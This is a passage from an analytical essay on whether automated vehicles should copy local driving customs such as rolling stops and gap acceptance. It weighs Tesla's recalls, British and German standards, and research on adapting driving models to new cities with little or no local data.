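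Templeton has a point about junctions that really are empty, since nobody is there to be hurt or misled. But the car can act only on what it detects. A full stop protects a cyclist the software has missed, because it gives the car and the cyclist more time to notice each other.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds because the filing doesn't give the number of rolling stops. Even 100,000 rolling stops without a crash would be compatible with a true crash rate as high as about 1 in 33,000 stops.

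A legislature can also legalize rolling stops if they are harmless enough, after hearing from pedestrians as well as drivers. According to Green Car Reports, several states now let cyclists roll through stop signs, though none was known to extend this to cars.

#### After the recall

In February 2023, after the earlier recall, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the test software. The behaviors listed in Fortune (2023) again included failing to come to a complete stop.

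By then Tesla was also changing how the software worked, and version 12 learned from video of human driving. At a demonstration covered by InsideEVs, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that, according to the company's data, only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. During the same drive, the car slowed for one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping.

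If the 0.5% figure is right, only about 50 of every 10,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign include the full stop the law requires. The figure probably depends on how strictly Tesla defines a stop. In 2022, engineers could remove rolling stops by disabling a function they had written. A policy that learned rolling stops from thousands of drivers has no such function, so the developer has to change the training or add a separate check.

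In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.88 million cars (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal (2025). That same month, Tesla revived a driving mode called Mad Max. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* describes reports of cars in that mode speeding and rolling through stop signs. NHTSA responded that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic law. It later extended Tesla's deadline for answering key questions to February 23, 2026, because the company needed to review thousands of records by hand (CBT News).

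Lambert (September 2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that a Tesla in New Jersey ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on at the time. The car may not have detected the sign, so the crash isn't in itself evidence that copying human rolling stops is dangerous.

Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that US regulators are examining whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted limits near schools, as many human drivers do. Because these taxis have nobody behind the wheel, the regulator can't answer that the driver is responsible, as it did about Mad Max.

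### When obeying the rule surprises people

Other road users plan around a local habit even if nobody approves of it, so a car that breaks their expectations can cause a crash. This gives people who favor local practice a good reply to the objection about frequency.

The evidence supports following local practices that are coordination conventions. In the simulations described earlier, cars trained in Singapore drifted left in Boston and hit oncoming traffic. In Yang and colleagues' crossing game, players collided when both claimed the road.

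The evidence on looser habits is thin. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) accepts that self-driving cars may drive in ways that feel different to people, and that this may bring new risks in mixed traffic. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that overcautious cars could make human drivers more aggressive. The consultation gives no count of crashes caused this way.

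Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. If Waymo's cars surprise people, the resulting crashes haven't come close to canceling the benefits. But the research covers only one company, and we can't tell from an overall rate how many of the remaining crashes began with a surprise.

Road users also differ in what they expect a car to do at a stop sign. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through at 5.6 mph may bump into it when it stops. If the driver behind is moving at that speed too, the impact is at most about 2.5 meters per second, and both people are inside cars. A pedestrian who expects the car to stop has no such protection if it rolls through. NHTSA warned in its documents on the 2023 recall that driving through intersections in an "unlawful or unpredictable manner" raises the risk of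 a crash, Fortune reported. A useful study would compare how often automated and human-driven cars get hit from behind at stop signs, per thousand full stops.

### Four cases compared

The three views give these answers:

| Case | Local values | Core standards | Law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Local side | Local side | Local side |
| Gap size at junctions | Local gap | Local gap, if it is safe | Yield, but no set number of seconds |
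| Rolling through stop signs | Depends on whether practice or approval counts | Probably stop | Stop |
| Preferring the young in a crash | Follow local opinion | Never | Depends on the country |

Nobody disputes the side of the road, where custom, law and safety all point the same way.

*Gap size* is awkward for the law-only view because a duty to yield doesn't specify 3 seconds or 4, so the developer has to get the number from somewhere else. Leaving the model unchanged means using the home population's number, which is also a custom. The other two views would both adopt the local gap if it is safe for this car. If 3-second gaps are safe only because drivers on the main road slow down, the developer must check that they also slow down for a car with nobody in it.

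The local-values view gives conflicting answers about rolling stops. If what matters is what people do, Tesla's figure implies that American cars should roll through stop signs. If what matters is approval, as in Leibo and colleagues' definition, a police ticket is a clear sign of disapproval, although other drivers may feel differently. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving asks for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which favors stopping, although it has no rule about stop signs.

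The sharpest conflict is over preferring the young. A system that adopted Moral Machine answers would favor the young everywhere, and more strongly in some countries than others. The commission's rule forbids this regardless of public opinion. In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required that autonomous vehicles not weigh human lives by personal characteristics, so the core-standards and law-only views agree there. The law-only view gives no guidance in a country whose law doesn't mention the question.

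A developer can avoid much of this conflict by not giving the crash-avoidance system any estimate of people's ages. The car then complies with the German rule and doesn't break any law elsewhere by favoring one age group. It also does what most of Bigman and Gray's American and British respondents wanted. But it goes against the wishes of communities that want children to come first. Such a preference may be common, since the slider data in Awad and colleagues' reply to Bigman and Gray leaned toward the young even though users could choose equal treatment. Those data combine users from all countries, so we can't tell from them which communities feel most strongly.

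### How official standards define good driving

Britain has gone further than most countries in defining whose driving an automated vehicle should match. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so the Act doesn't demand perfect obedience. The Act also requires the government to write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport says the law assesses human drivers against the same benchmark.

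The government published draft principles in June 2026 and consulted on them until September 9. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

Before the Act, the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland had considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault for an accident, and a driver who is safer than average. According to the draft, careful and competent is a higher standard than average because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. The draft describes the standard through behaviors, such as anticipating hazards, instead of setting a target for crashes. Self-driving cars have not yet covered enough distance in Britain for crash statistics to be conclusive.

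Three of the draft's ten principles affect norm models directly. A vehicle should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road. It should behave predictably, in ways that other road users understand. Its design should account for the territory where it will operate. If developers use data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired and attentive and who follow the rules.

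That last requirement rules out treating recorded traffic in Leeds as the standard. Meeting it could also take a lot of recordings. If only 0.5% of British drivers stopped fully at stop signs, 100,000 recorded approaches would yield 500 usable ones. Filtering out the other drivers could change other norms the model learns. Drivers who always stop may also wait for longer gaps, so a model trained only on them could be more hesitant at junctions than careful local drivers generally are.

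Other authorities are using similar language. A United Nations regulation on automated driving, which was expected to take effect in early 2027 if adopted, would require safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. Similar wording doesn't guarantee the same norm, because a Dutch examiner and a British one may disagree about what careful driving looks like at a crowded junction.

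Germany's commission would allow systems that keep learning on the road only if they make driving safer and don't undermine its other rules. Under that rule, a car could adopt the local following distance, but not a local habit of putting cyclists at risk.

### Whose norm counts within a place

A city doesn't have a single norm, and the average driver doesn't represent everyone who uses its roads. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. Suppose human drivers injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, and self-driving cars injure 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same distance. Total injuries fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrian injuries rise by half. As a safeguard, the British draft calls for vehicles to avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

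Evidence of what a community accepts also tends to leave out the people most at risk. If drivers in a town rarely yield at crossings, recordings will show a stable local practice, and drivers may be content with it. The pedestrians waiting at the curb have adapted to the practice but may not approve of it. A developer should ask them before teaching a car to drive the same way. The German commission's ninth rule also prohibits those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

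Minorities lose out when a model learns an average, as it did for each group in the kitchen experiment. If 90% of pedestrians are comfortable when a car passes 1 meter away, but the other 10%, many of them elderly or blind, need 1.5 meters, the average is 1.05 meters. That is hardly better for the minority than 1 meter. Leaving 1.5 meters for everyone would usually inconvenience the majority very little. An average is a sensible target only when erring in either direction does about the same harm.

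Some differences can't be accommodated like this. A street, for example, can have only one rule about which side to drive on. Leibo and colleagues observe that every decision about a shared system creates winners and losers, and that a society also has to keep the losers engaged. The operator of a fleet of cars could do this by keeping a public record of the local practices it has adopted and giving residents a way to object.

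Visitors may know the published rules but can't be expected to know local customs. A tourist on the main road may not realize that local drivers slow down for cars that pull out into a 3-second gap. An automated car that has learned to rely on this custom will also pull out in front of the tourist, who may not slow down. The car can still learn that local drivers usually slow down and use this to predict what they will do, but it should pull out only when it has enough room even if the next driver doesn't know the custom.

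## Adapting with a small amount of local data

A developer who has decided that a car should adopt a local practice, such as the size of gap that drivers accept, could train a new model on local recordings, but many cities have few of them. The policy cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenarios reached its goal only 55.5% of the time in Singapore. With less data, the developer can train a shared part of the model on plentiful data from elsewhere, keep it fixed, and then refit a much smaller part to the local recordings.

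Suppose the shared part of the model predicts how much progress and risk each action will bring, and the local part sets the weight given to each. At a busy junction, taking a 3-second gap brings 3 units of progress and 4 of risk, while waiting brings 1 of each. Drivers in the home city weight progress and risk equally, so taking the gap is worth 3 − 4 = −1, waiting is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and the car waits. If drivers in the target city give risk half as much weight, taking the gap is worth 3 − 2 = 1, waiting is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the car goes. Adapting to the target city therefore requires estimating only the weight on risk, which takes far less data than learning to drive.

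This works only if the shared part captures whatever differs between the two places. If local drivers pull out only after an oncoming driver flashes their headlights, adjusting the weights on progress and risk will not reproduce the habit.

### Twelve numbers for a driving culture

Lu and colleagues built the best-documented version for driving norms, which they call data-light inverse reinforcement learning. Their local part is a list of 12 numbers, $w$, which they call the driving culture. They assume that the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is a weighted sum of 12 features of that moment:

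$$R(s,a) = \Phi(s,a) \cdot w$$

Drivers also care about what happens next, so the shared part, $\Psi$, adds up the features that the driver can expect from now on:

$$\Psi(s,a) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.9^t\, \Phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The factor of 0.9 makes the near future count for more. A feature ten steps ahead has about a third of the weight of a present one. The total value of an action is then $\Psi(s,a) \cdot w$. To move a model from Germany to China, the researchers took three steps:

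1. They set all 12 numbers in $w$ to one and trained a neural network, which supplies $\Psi$, on German highway recordings. The network reads four successive snapshots of a car's speed, its acceleration and its time to collision with neighbors in eight directions. It outputs the car's next acceleration, forward and sideways, and training brings this closer to what the German driver did.
2. They froze the network.
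3. They adjusted only $w$, using a small amount of Chinese data, until the outputs matched Chinese drivers as closely as possible.

The first step trains the network only on German drivers and keeps $w$ fixed, so $\Psi$ captures everything about how they drive, without separating any habits peculiar to Germany from those shared with other countries. The third step can then only change the weight on each of $\Psi$'s 12 outputs. Training on several countries at once, with a separate $w$ for each, would encourage $\Psi$ to capture what the countries share.

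The network learns its own features, so a developer can't tell by looking at $w$ which of its 12 numbers stands for patience. A developer who wants to adopt the local following distance but not the local speeding would have to remove the speeding drivers from the local data first, because fitting $w$ to ordinary recordings will adopt some of both.

### What recalibration improved

The German recordings cover about 44,500 km of driving, the Chinese ones 6,541 km and the American ones 5,068 km. Lu and colleagues used 1.33% of the Chinese data and 2.2% of the American data to refit $w$. If those percentages refer to distance, they come to about 87 km and 111 km.

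The researchers' main safety measure is time to collision, which is meant to show how soon two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. On 100 randomly selected cases, they compared each model's times with those of the recorded drivers. The "local model" in this table is a separate neural network trained only on data from the target country:

| Model | Local data used | Error in China (seconds) | Error in the US (seconds) |
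|---|---|---|---|
| German model, unadapted | None | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| German model, recalibrated | 1.33% (China), 2.2% (US) | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Local model | 30% | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Local model | 80% | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Recalibration cut the error by about two-thirds in China and by more than 90% in the United States. Comparing the first two rows is the fairest comparison in the study because both use the same kind of model. It is good evidence that refitting 12 numbers can bring a model's driving closer to a new set of recordings.

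It's less clear what a 5.5-second error means on the road. The researchers' formula divides the distance between two cars by the difference in their speeds, regardless of which car is faster. A car 20 meters ahead and pulling away at 2 meters per second therefore counts as 10 seconds from a collision, even though the gap is growing. The formula then adds a similar figure for sideways movement and averages over all the neighboring cars. Tiny differences in speed also produce huge times. At a difference of 0.1 meters per second, the same 20 meters counts as 200 seconds. The measure reflects how a car moves relative to its neighbors, but a lower error doesn't show that the car is safer.

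On other measures, the unadapted model was already close. Lu and colleagues sorted drivers into conservative, moderate and aggressive thirds. The aggressive third in China averaged 15.1 meters per second, and the German model averaged 15.4 both before and after recalibration. Across all three groups in both countries, the unadapted model's average speed was within 0.3 meters per second of the drivers' actual average.

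Positive and negative errors can cancel out in an average but not in a root-mean-square error, which the researchers also report. By that measure, recalibration cut the speed error in the United States from 2.3 meters per second to 0.09, but the acceleration error there rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.46 meters per second squared.

Some of the paper's smaller figures look like copying mistakes. In two sample cases, one Chinese and one American, the recalibrated model's average acceleration errors are the same to four decimal places (0.0054 forward and 0.0117 sideways in both). In each country, the error for forward speed also equals the error for forward acceleration, although the two are measured in different units. The time-to-collision results don't have this problem, but someone should rerun the analysis before relying on the rest.

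### A weak local baseline

The study's headline claim is that the method reduces dependence on local data by 98.67%, which is 100% minus the 1.33% of the Chinese data that the researchers used. To justify this figure, they need to show that a developer would otherwise have needed nearly all of the data, and they rely on the local model to show this.

The local model is an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, with none of the German model's structure. With 30% of the Chinese data, its error was 8.0 seconds, while the German model's was 5.5 with no Chinese data. In the United States, the figures were 11.4 and 5.3. The LSTM is probably just a worse model, since it is hard to believe that German driving is a better guide to Chinese driving than 30% of the Chinese recordings are.

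The same problem affects the results on lane changes. With all the Chinese data, the LSTM changed lanes in 33% of trajectories, close to the recalibrated model's 32% and to the real drivers' rate. With 5% of the data, it did so in 53%. This shows that an LSTM needs a lot of data, but not how much the researchers' own design would need if trained from scratch on Chinese data.

Two more runs would settle this. The first would train the full German design from scratch on the same 1.33% of Chinese data. If it did nearly as well as the recalibrated model, the German data would be contributing little. The second would train an LSTM on German data and fine-tune it on the Chinese sample. If it did nearly as well as the recalibrated model, ordinary fine-tuning would be enough, without the division into archetype and culture.

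### Congestion or culture

The three sets of recordings differ in much more than the nationality of the drivers:

| | Germany | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | highD | AD4CHE | NGSIM |
| Length of recording | 16.5 hours | 5.12 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Places | 6 sites near Cologne | 11 road segments | 2 sites in California |
| Speed | Average 101 km/h | Average 29 km/h | No vehicle averaged over 75 km/h |

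The Chinese drivers were slow because they were in traffic jams. The Chinese dataset that Lu and colleagues cite is AD4CHE (Aerial Dataset for China's Congested Highways and Expressways), whose creators set out to record congestion, according to *PPTNet* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025). DroneNR's *ZYT AD4CHE drone dataset* (2024) gives its length as 6,540.7 km, which matches Lu and colleagues' figure. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that the German recordings mainly contain higher-speed driving, and that a dataset with more traffic jams would be better for testing slow driving.

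The American data were recorded on two days in 2005. Cameras filmed Interstate 80 near San Francisco for 45 minutes on April 13 (*Act to Reason*, 2021) and US Highway 101 in Los Angeles from 7:50 to 8:35 a.m. on June 15 (*Microscopic driving theory with oscillatory congested states*, 2014). The speed limit was 105 km/h, but traffic was so dense that no driver averaged more than 75 km/h (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, *The highD Dataset*, 2018).

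Krajewski and colleagues also found 0.45 lane changes per vehicle in the American data and 0.10 in their own German data. They attribute the difference partly to heavier traffic and to the roads, which had five or six lanes in each direction in California and two or three in Germany. A driver with six lanes has more chances to change lanes, whatever the local culture. Lu and colleagues' model has no input for the number of lanes or the speed limit, so when they refit $w$, any effect of the road goes into the 12 numbers meant to represent culture.

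A model refitted to local data may also learn the measurement errors in that data. Drivers in the American data accelerate at an average of 1.1 to 1.4 meters per second squared, depending on their driving style, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 in the Chinese data. Californians may in fact accelerate harder, but the original American tracks are known for unrealistic speeds and accelerations, and for cars that appear to drive through each other.

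The speed results suggest that congestion explains much of the difference between the two datasets. German drivers averaged about 28 meters per second, but the German model drove at 2 to 15 meters per second in the Chinese recordings before any training on Chinese drivers. It slowed down because its inputs include its own speed and the movement of the cars around it. In the terms used earlier, most of the difference in speed is input shift.

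A matched comparison, like those described earlier for measuring populations, could show how much norm shift remains when traffic conditions are similar. The researchers could refit $w$ to German traffic jams and test it in China. If it did as well there as the $w$ refitted to Chinese drivers, the 12 numbers would reflect congestion rather than a difference in norms. The German dataset may have too few jams for this, but a drone could record more near Cologne in a few afternoons.

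It matters in practice because the recalibrated car will also drive in light traffic. DroneNR reports a top speed of 80 km/h in the Chinese recordings. A $w$ fitted to them might suit crowded expressways in any country but be wrong for empty ones in China.

### Training one model on many cities

A developer can train one model on data from many places and give it the location as an input, instead of refitting part of a model for each new place. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a model called AnyD, trained on three public datasets that together cover ten American cities and Singapore. The model receives an image from the car's front camera, the car's speed, a command such as "turn left", and a label for the city. It predicts where a human driver would be at five moments over the next 2.5 seconds.

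The city label changes which parts of the image the model relies on. The model extracts 512 kinds of visual feature, then uses a learned description of the city to strengthen or weaken each one. Given the same image, it focused on the middle and right of the scene with the Boston label and on the left with the Singapore label, as left-hand traffic would require.

AnyD's predictions were off by 1.05 meters on average across the 11 cities, compared with 1.16 for the same planner without the city label or AnyD's new training objectives. Adding the label to the inputs reduced the error by only 2 centimeters, to 1.14 meters. Using the label to reweight the image features reduced it to 1.09, and the new objectives account for the rest. One of those objectives also uses the city labels, so knowing the city may account for as much as the full 11-centimeter improvement.

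The city label also carries information unrelated to norms. Different companies recorded the three datasets with different cars and cameras, so the label is a good clue to which camera took the picture. Zhu and colleagues found that the model treats Miami unusually, which they attribute to its tropical scenery. They could measure how much of the benefit comes from norms by recording all the cities with the same equipment.

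Singapore is the best test of norms in the data because it is the only city where traffic keeps left. AnyD's error there was 1.03 meters, compared with 1.10 for the same planner without the city label. But TCP, a rival planner that has no city label, had an error of 1.01. A model can often infer from the image which side to drive on. Across types of driving, the average error fell most on highways, from 7.66 meters to 1.37. At stop signs, where local habits might matter, it rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

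The researchers also ran AnyD in a simulator with three towns. They changed one to left-hand traffic and filled another with faster drivers and jaywalkers. AnyD's driving score, which combines how much of the route a car completes with a penalty for infractions, was 0.50, compared with 0.36 for an older planner. That planner differs from AnyD in other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to the location label.

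#### Cities with little or no data

AnyD helps less where data are scarce. Zhu and colleagues increased the capacity of the part of the model that handles location. Using three attention heads instead of one (each head is a separate way of weighting the image features) cut the error from 1.09 to 0.98 meters in cities with plenty of data, but only from 1.27 to 1.22 in cities with fewer than 10,000 frames. With five heads, the error in the cities with less data rose to 1.28, probably because the model was memorizing the few examples it had. In another version, each city shared only what its copy of the model had learned, not its raw data. The average error across cities improved to 0.98, but the error in Austin, one of the small datasets, rose from 1.16 to 1.50.

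Online video can make up for some of the shortage. The researchers had the model predict the driver's path in 10 hours of YouTube driving footage from the 11 cities, then used the predictions on which three versions of the model agreed as extra training data. This cut the error in Mountain View from 1.40 to 1.23. The videos can teach a model what local streets look like, which helps with input shift. But the paths are the model's guesses rather than measurements, so if all three versions are wrong about a local norm in the same way, the error stays in the training data and the model learns it again.

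A city missing from the training data has no label, so the operator has to borrow another city's, and it isn't obvious which. Boston's label would probably work for Providence, which is an hour away. For London, the only label from a place with left-hand traffic is Singapore's, but that label also reflects Singapore's scenery and driving habits.

The researchers added local recordings from Guangzhou, in China, and continued training the model on all 12 cities. AnyD's error in Guangzhou was then 0.84 meters, barely lower than the 0.87 meters of an older planner given the same extra training. AnyD's advantage was in the other 11 cities, where its average error stayed at about 1.05 meters while the older planner's rose from 1.24 to 1.33. The label lets a model store what is different about Guangzhou separately, so learning it doesn't make the model worse in Boston. The researchers don't report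 AnyD's error in Guangzhou before this extra training, so we don't know how much the local data helped.

One label per city may also be too coarse. In a further experiment, the researchers used GPS traces to divide cities into neighborhoods, and the error in Miami fell from 1.60 to 1.11 when the model distinguished the beach from downtown. These figures must come from a different setup, since the main results give Miami an error of 0.95 with a single label. The improvement is consistent with the wide variation between districts of Singapore in the earlier collision tests.

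### Wayve's road results

Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving software, reports similar results from real roads. It trains one large model on data from many countries and adds a little from each new market. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports that the company collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks. The model learned to merge onto freeways and turn right on red, and its performance approached its level in Britain.

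EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model did poorly when it first drove in the United States with no American data. It improved fivefold after 100 hours of data, and another 400 hours "led to a 40X improvement". It's not clear whether the 40X is measured from the starting level or from the level after the first 100 hours, which would make the total improvement 200-fold.

Neither account specifies what Wayve was measuring. If it was the distance driven before the safety driver had to take over, a fortyfold improvement could mean going from 100 meters to 4 km, which would still require constant supervision, or from 10 km to 400 km. Readers can't tell which without the starting figure, and they would also need the British figure to interpret "approaching" British performance.

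Wayve also reports that its model did three times as well when first tested in Germany as it had when first tested in the United States. The company credits the variety of its training data. But the model had already learned to drive on the right in America before it was tested in Germany, whereas its training before the American test was in Britain, where cars drive on the left. Germany may also have been the easier test. Testing a model trained only on British data in Germany would show how much the American data contributed.

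In Japan, Wayve's model drove on the first day without local data and doubled its score on an internal metric within a month, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025). EVMagz reports that local recordings made up 1% of the data at that point and 2% after three months. The finished model had improved by 275% in Japan and by 150% in Britain. Wayve's 1% is a share of a very large collection, whereas the similarly small percentages in Lu and colleagues' study are shares of a small Chinese dataset, equivalent to about three hours of driving by one car. The 500 hours Wayve needed in America is probably a better guide to how much data a company should plan to collect, since its model has to deal with junctions, signs and pedestrians as well as highway traffic.

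#### Ninety cities in ninety days

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a tour of 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia without retraining between cities. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours with a human supervising. By February 2026, the total had passed 500 cities, according to a company statement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

This is the widest road test of zero-shot transfer that anyone has described, but the model already had some data from most of the first 90 cities. It had none from 14% of them and a little from another 47%. A new city also doesn't always have a new driving culture. Wayve's slides give Minato as an example of a place with no data, but Minato is a district of Tokyo, where the company already had a fleet collecting recordings. Wayve doesn't say how often the supervisors intervened, or whether they did so more often in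 places with no data. Publishing interventions per 1,000 km for each group of cities would answer most of these questions.

A Tokyo robotaxi pilot using Wayve's system, planned for late 2026, will begin with a trained safety operator in each car, according to Barchart's *Wayve, Uber and Nissan announce collaboration on robotaxis*.

### What a hundred observations can tell

Whichever method a developer uses, the local data have to represent the target population. Suppose the developer wants to know how often drivers yield to pedestrians at crossings without signals, watches 100 drivers, and sees 30 of them yield. If the observations are independent, the 95% margin of error is

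$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.09$$

If 30 of 100 drivers observed in a city yield, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. That is enough to tell this city from one where 60% of drivers yield, but not from one where 35% do. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many observations. Rare behavior may not show up in the sample at all. If 2% of drivers do something dangerous, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 will do it.

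Observations are often not independent. Suppose the 100 come from 10 taxi drivers whom the developer has recorded 10 times each. Some drivers nearly always yield and others hardly ever do, so the tenth observation of the same driver adds little. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of observations per driver and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between drivers. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large. The 100 observations are then worth about 27 independent ones, and the margin grows from 9 points to 17.

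Taking all the observations from one junction can be worse. Suppose yielding rates vary between the city's junctions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because some have better sight lines or slower traffic. With 100 observations from one junction, the margin for the city as a whole is about 21 points. Watching that junction for a year would only reduce the margin to 20, because the extra observations wouldn't show how other junctions differ. Ten observations at each of ten junctions, the same total, give a margin of about 11 points.

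Lu and colleagues' American test had a related weakness. The distances they tested on add up to the whole of each dataset, so the sample used to refit $w$ came from the same roads as the test and, in the American case, the same two days. Their result shows that a little data from a road can predict the rest of the traffic on that road, but a developer usually needs predictions for roads that nobody has recorded.

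Data from other cities can make an estimate based on little local data more stable, much as the group average did in Kim and colleagues' model of moral choices. For example, if yielding rates in other cities average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, combining that with the 30% seen at a single junction gives an estimate of about 37% for the new city. If the observations are spread over ten junctions, the local data get more weight and the combined estimate is about 32%. But if the new city really is unusual, data from other cities can move the estimate away from its true rate until more local data arrive.

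### Who is missing from a small sample

The margins above cover only random sampling error. They don't cover the error from leaving out people who had no chance of being in the sample, and collecting more data in the same way won't add those people.

The highway datasets show how easily a sample can leave out some conditions and road users. Krajewski and colleagues flew their drone only between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., in sunny and windless weather, so their recordings include no driving at night or in heavy rain. They also include very few motorcyclists, because most of the filming took place in winter. A model refitted to such a sample will apply habits learned from sunny daytime driving to driving at night.

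Recording from cars leaves out different people than recording from drones does. Drivers who volunteer to be recorded may not be typical, as Krajewski and colleagues note, and they know they are being watched. Other road users may behave differently around a test car with sensors on its roof. Data from car manufacturers will over-represent people who can afford a recent model, who could be a small minority in a city where most traffic is old vans and motor scooters.

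Pedestrians who find a crossing frightening are also missing from the data, because they have stopped using it. If older people take a longer route to avoid a junction where nobody yields, recordings from the junction will show mostly young and confident pedestrians who accept short gaps. A car that learns from these recordings will not make the junction any easier for other people to cross.

Even groups that do appear in the local data may be too small to learn from. If wheelchair users make up 5% of a sample of 100 pedestrians, the developer has five observations of how drivers treat them, and a margin of error of around 40 percentage points. Reducing that to 9 points takes about 100 observations of wheelchair users, which means recording 2,000 pedestrians if the developer samples them as they pass. It's quicker to record near a hospital or an accessible station, then weight the results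 so that wheelchair users count only for their real share when estimating the city's average.

Some places have no usable recordings. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fall short in remote rural areas and in countries where self-driving technology is less developed, because fitting even 12 numbers requires some recorded local driving.

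## Adapting from maps and written rules, without local demonstrations

A place with no recordings of local driving may still have a lane-level map and a published traffic code. Both cost much less to get than recordings, and researchers have used each to adapt driving models.

### Practicing on the target city's map

The policy cloned from Boston drivers reached its goal in only 42% of Singapore scenes. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* presents a method for adapting it, called NOMAD, which needs the target city's map, its speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. It has three steps:

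1. Build practice scenes. A program places cars on the map's lanes, facing the way each lane runs. Traffic density determines how many cars there are, and the speed limit determines roughly how fast they start. Each moving car gets a goal further along its route. The researchers made eight scenes from each of 3,200 pieces of the Singapore map, or 25,600 in all.
2. Start from the home policy, which already drives somewhat like a person.
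3. Train the policy by self-play, which makes rewarded actions more likely.

A car earns 1 for reaching its goal, and loses 0.75 for colliding and 0.75 for leaving the road. Nothing in this reward favors driving like a person, so the researchers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the home policy. Training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{reward}}(\theta) - \lambda\, E\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^0(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

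The first term is higher when the new policy, $\pi_\theta$, collects more reward. In the second term, $\pi^0$ is the home policy, $o_t$ is what the car observes at time step $t$, and $H$ is the number of time steps in a scene (90, or 9 seconds). $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the home policy's. The weight $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 0.08 for every city, determines how heavily this difference is penalized.

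Suppose the home policy, facing a 3-second gap, waits 90% of the time and enters 10% of the time. A new policy that does the same has a $D_{\text{KL}}$ of 0. This rises to 0.37 if the new policy waits half the time, 1.8 if it waits 10% of the time, and 3.8 if it waits 1% of the time. The penalty is largest when the new policy almost stops doing something that the home policy usually did.

### What the practice improved

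The researchers saved the policy at many points during training and picked the versions that no other version beat on both success and realism. These reached their goals in 87% to 94% of Singapore scenes, with realism scores of 0.757 to 0.770, compared with 0.680 for the unadapted policy. Some versions beat replays of the Singapore drivers, which succeeded in 88% of scenes, because a policy, unlike a replay, can correct small rounding errors as it drives. Policies moved from Singapore also improved, reaching their goals in 72% to 89% of Boston scenes and 80% to 86% of Pittsburgh scenes.

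Three other training runs help to explain the improvement:

- *No home policy.* A policy trained from scratch on the Singapore map, with the same reward and no penalty, reached its goal about 99% of the time. Its realism score leveled off between 0.65 and 0.70.
- *No target map.* As described earlier, self-play in Boston alone helped much less.
- *Local demonstrations.* The researchers cloned drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenarios and then trained that policy by self-play in Singapore. It did only modestly better than NOMAD.

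Practicing on the right map accounts for most of the gain in success, and starting from some kind of human driving accounts for much of the realism. The test scenes have too little traffic for local habits to make much difference, so the third run is only weak evidence that those habits hardly matter.

The adapted policy improved mostly at staying on the road. The failure rate in Singapore fell from 57.7% to 7.7%, and about 35 of those 50 percentage points came from cars no longer leaving the road. The map component of the realism score also rose, from about 0.55 to more than 0.87, but the component for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. That component is the closest measure of driving style, and by it the adapted policy was less like Singapore drivers than the unadapted Boston policy was.

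The practice scenes may have contributed to that decline. Each scene lasts 9 seconds, and the program places goals, on average, about as far away as the car would travel in that time at its starting speed. About half the cars must therefore speed up to arrive in time, regardless of what local drivers would do.

### Home habits that survive the practice

The penalty applies equally to every part of the home policy, so it preserves habits specific to Boston as well as general driving skill. The policy changes only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

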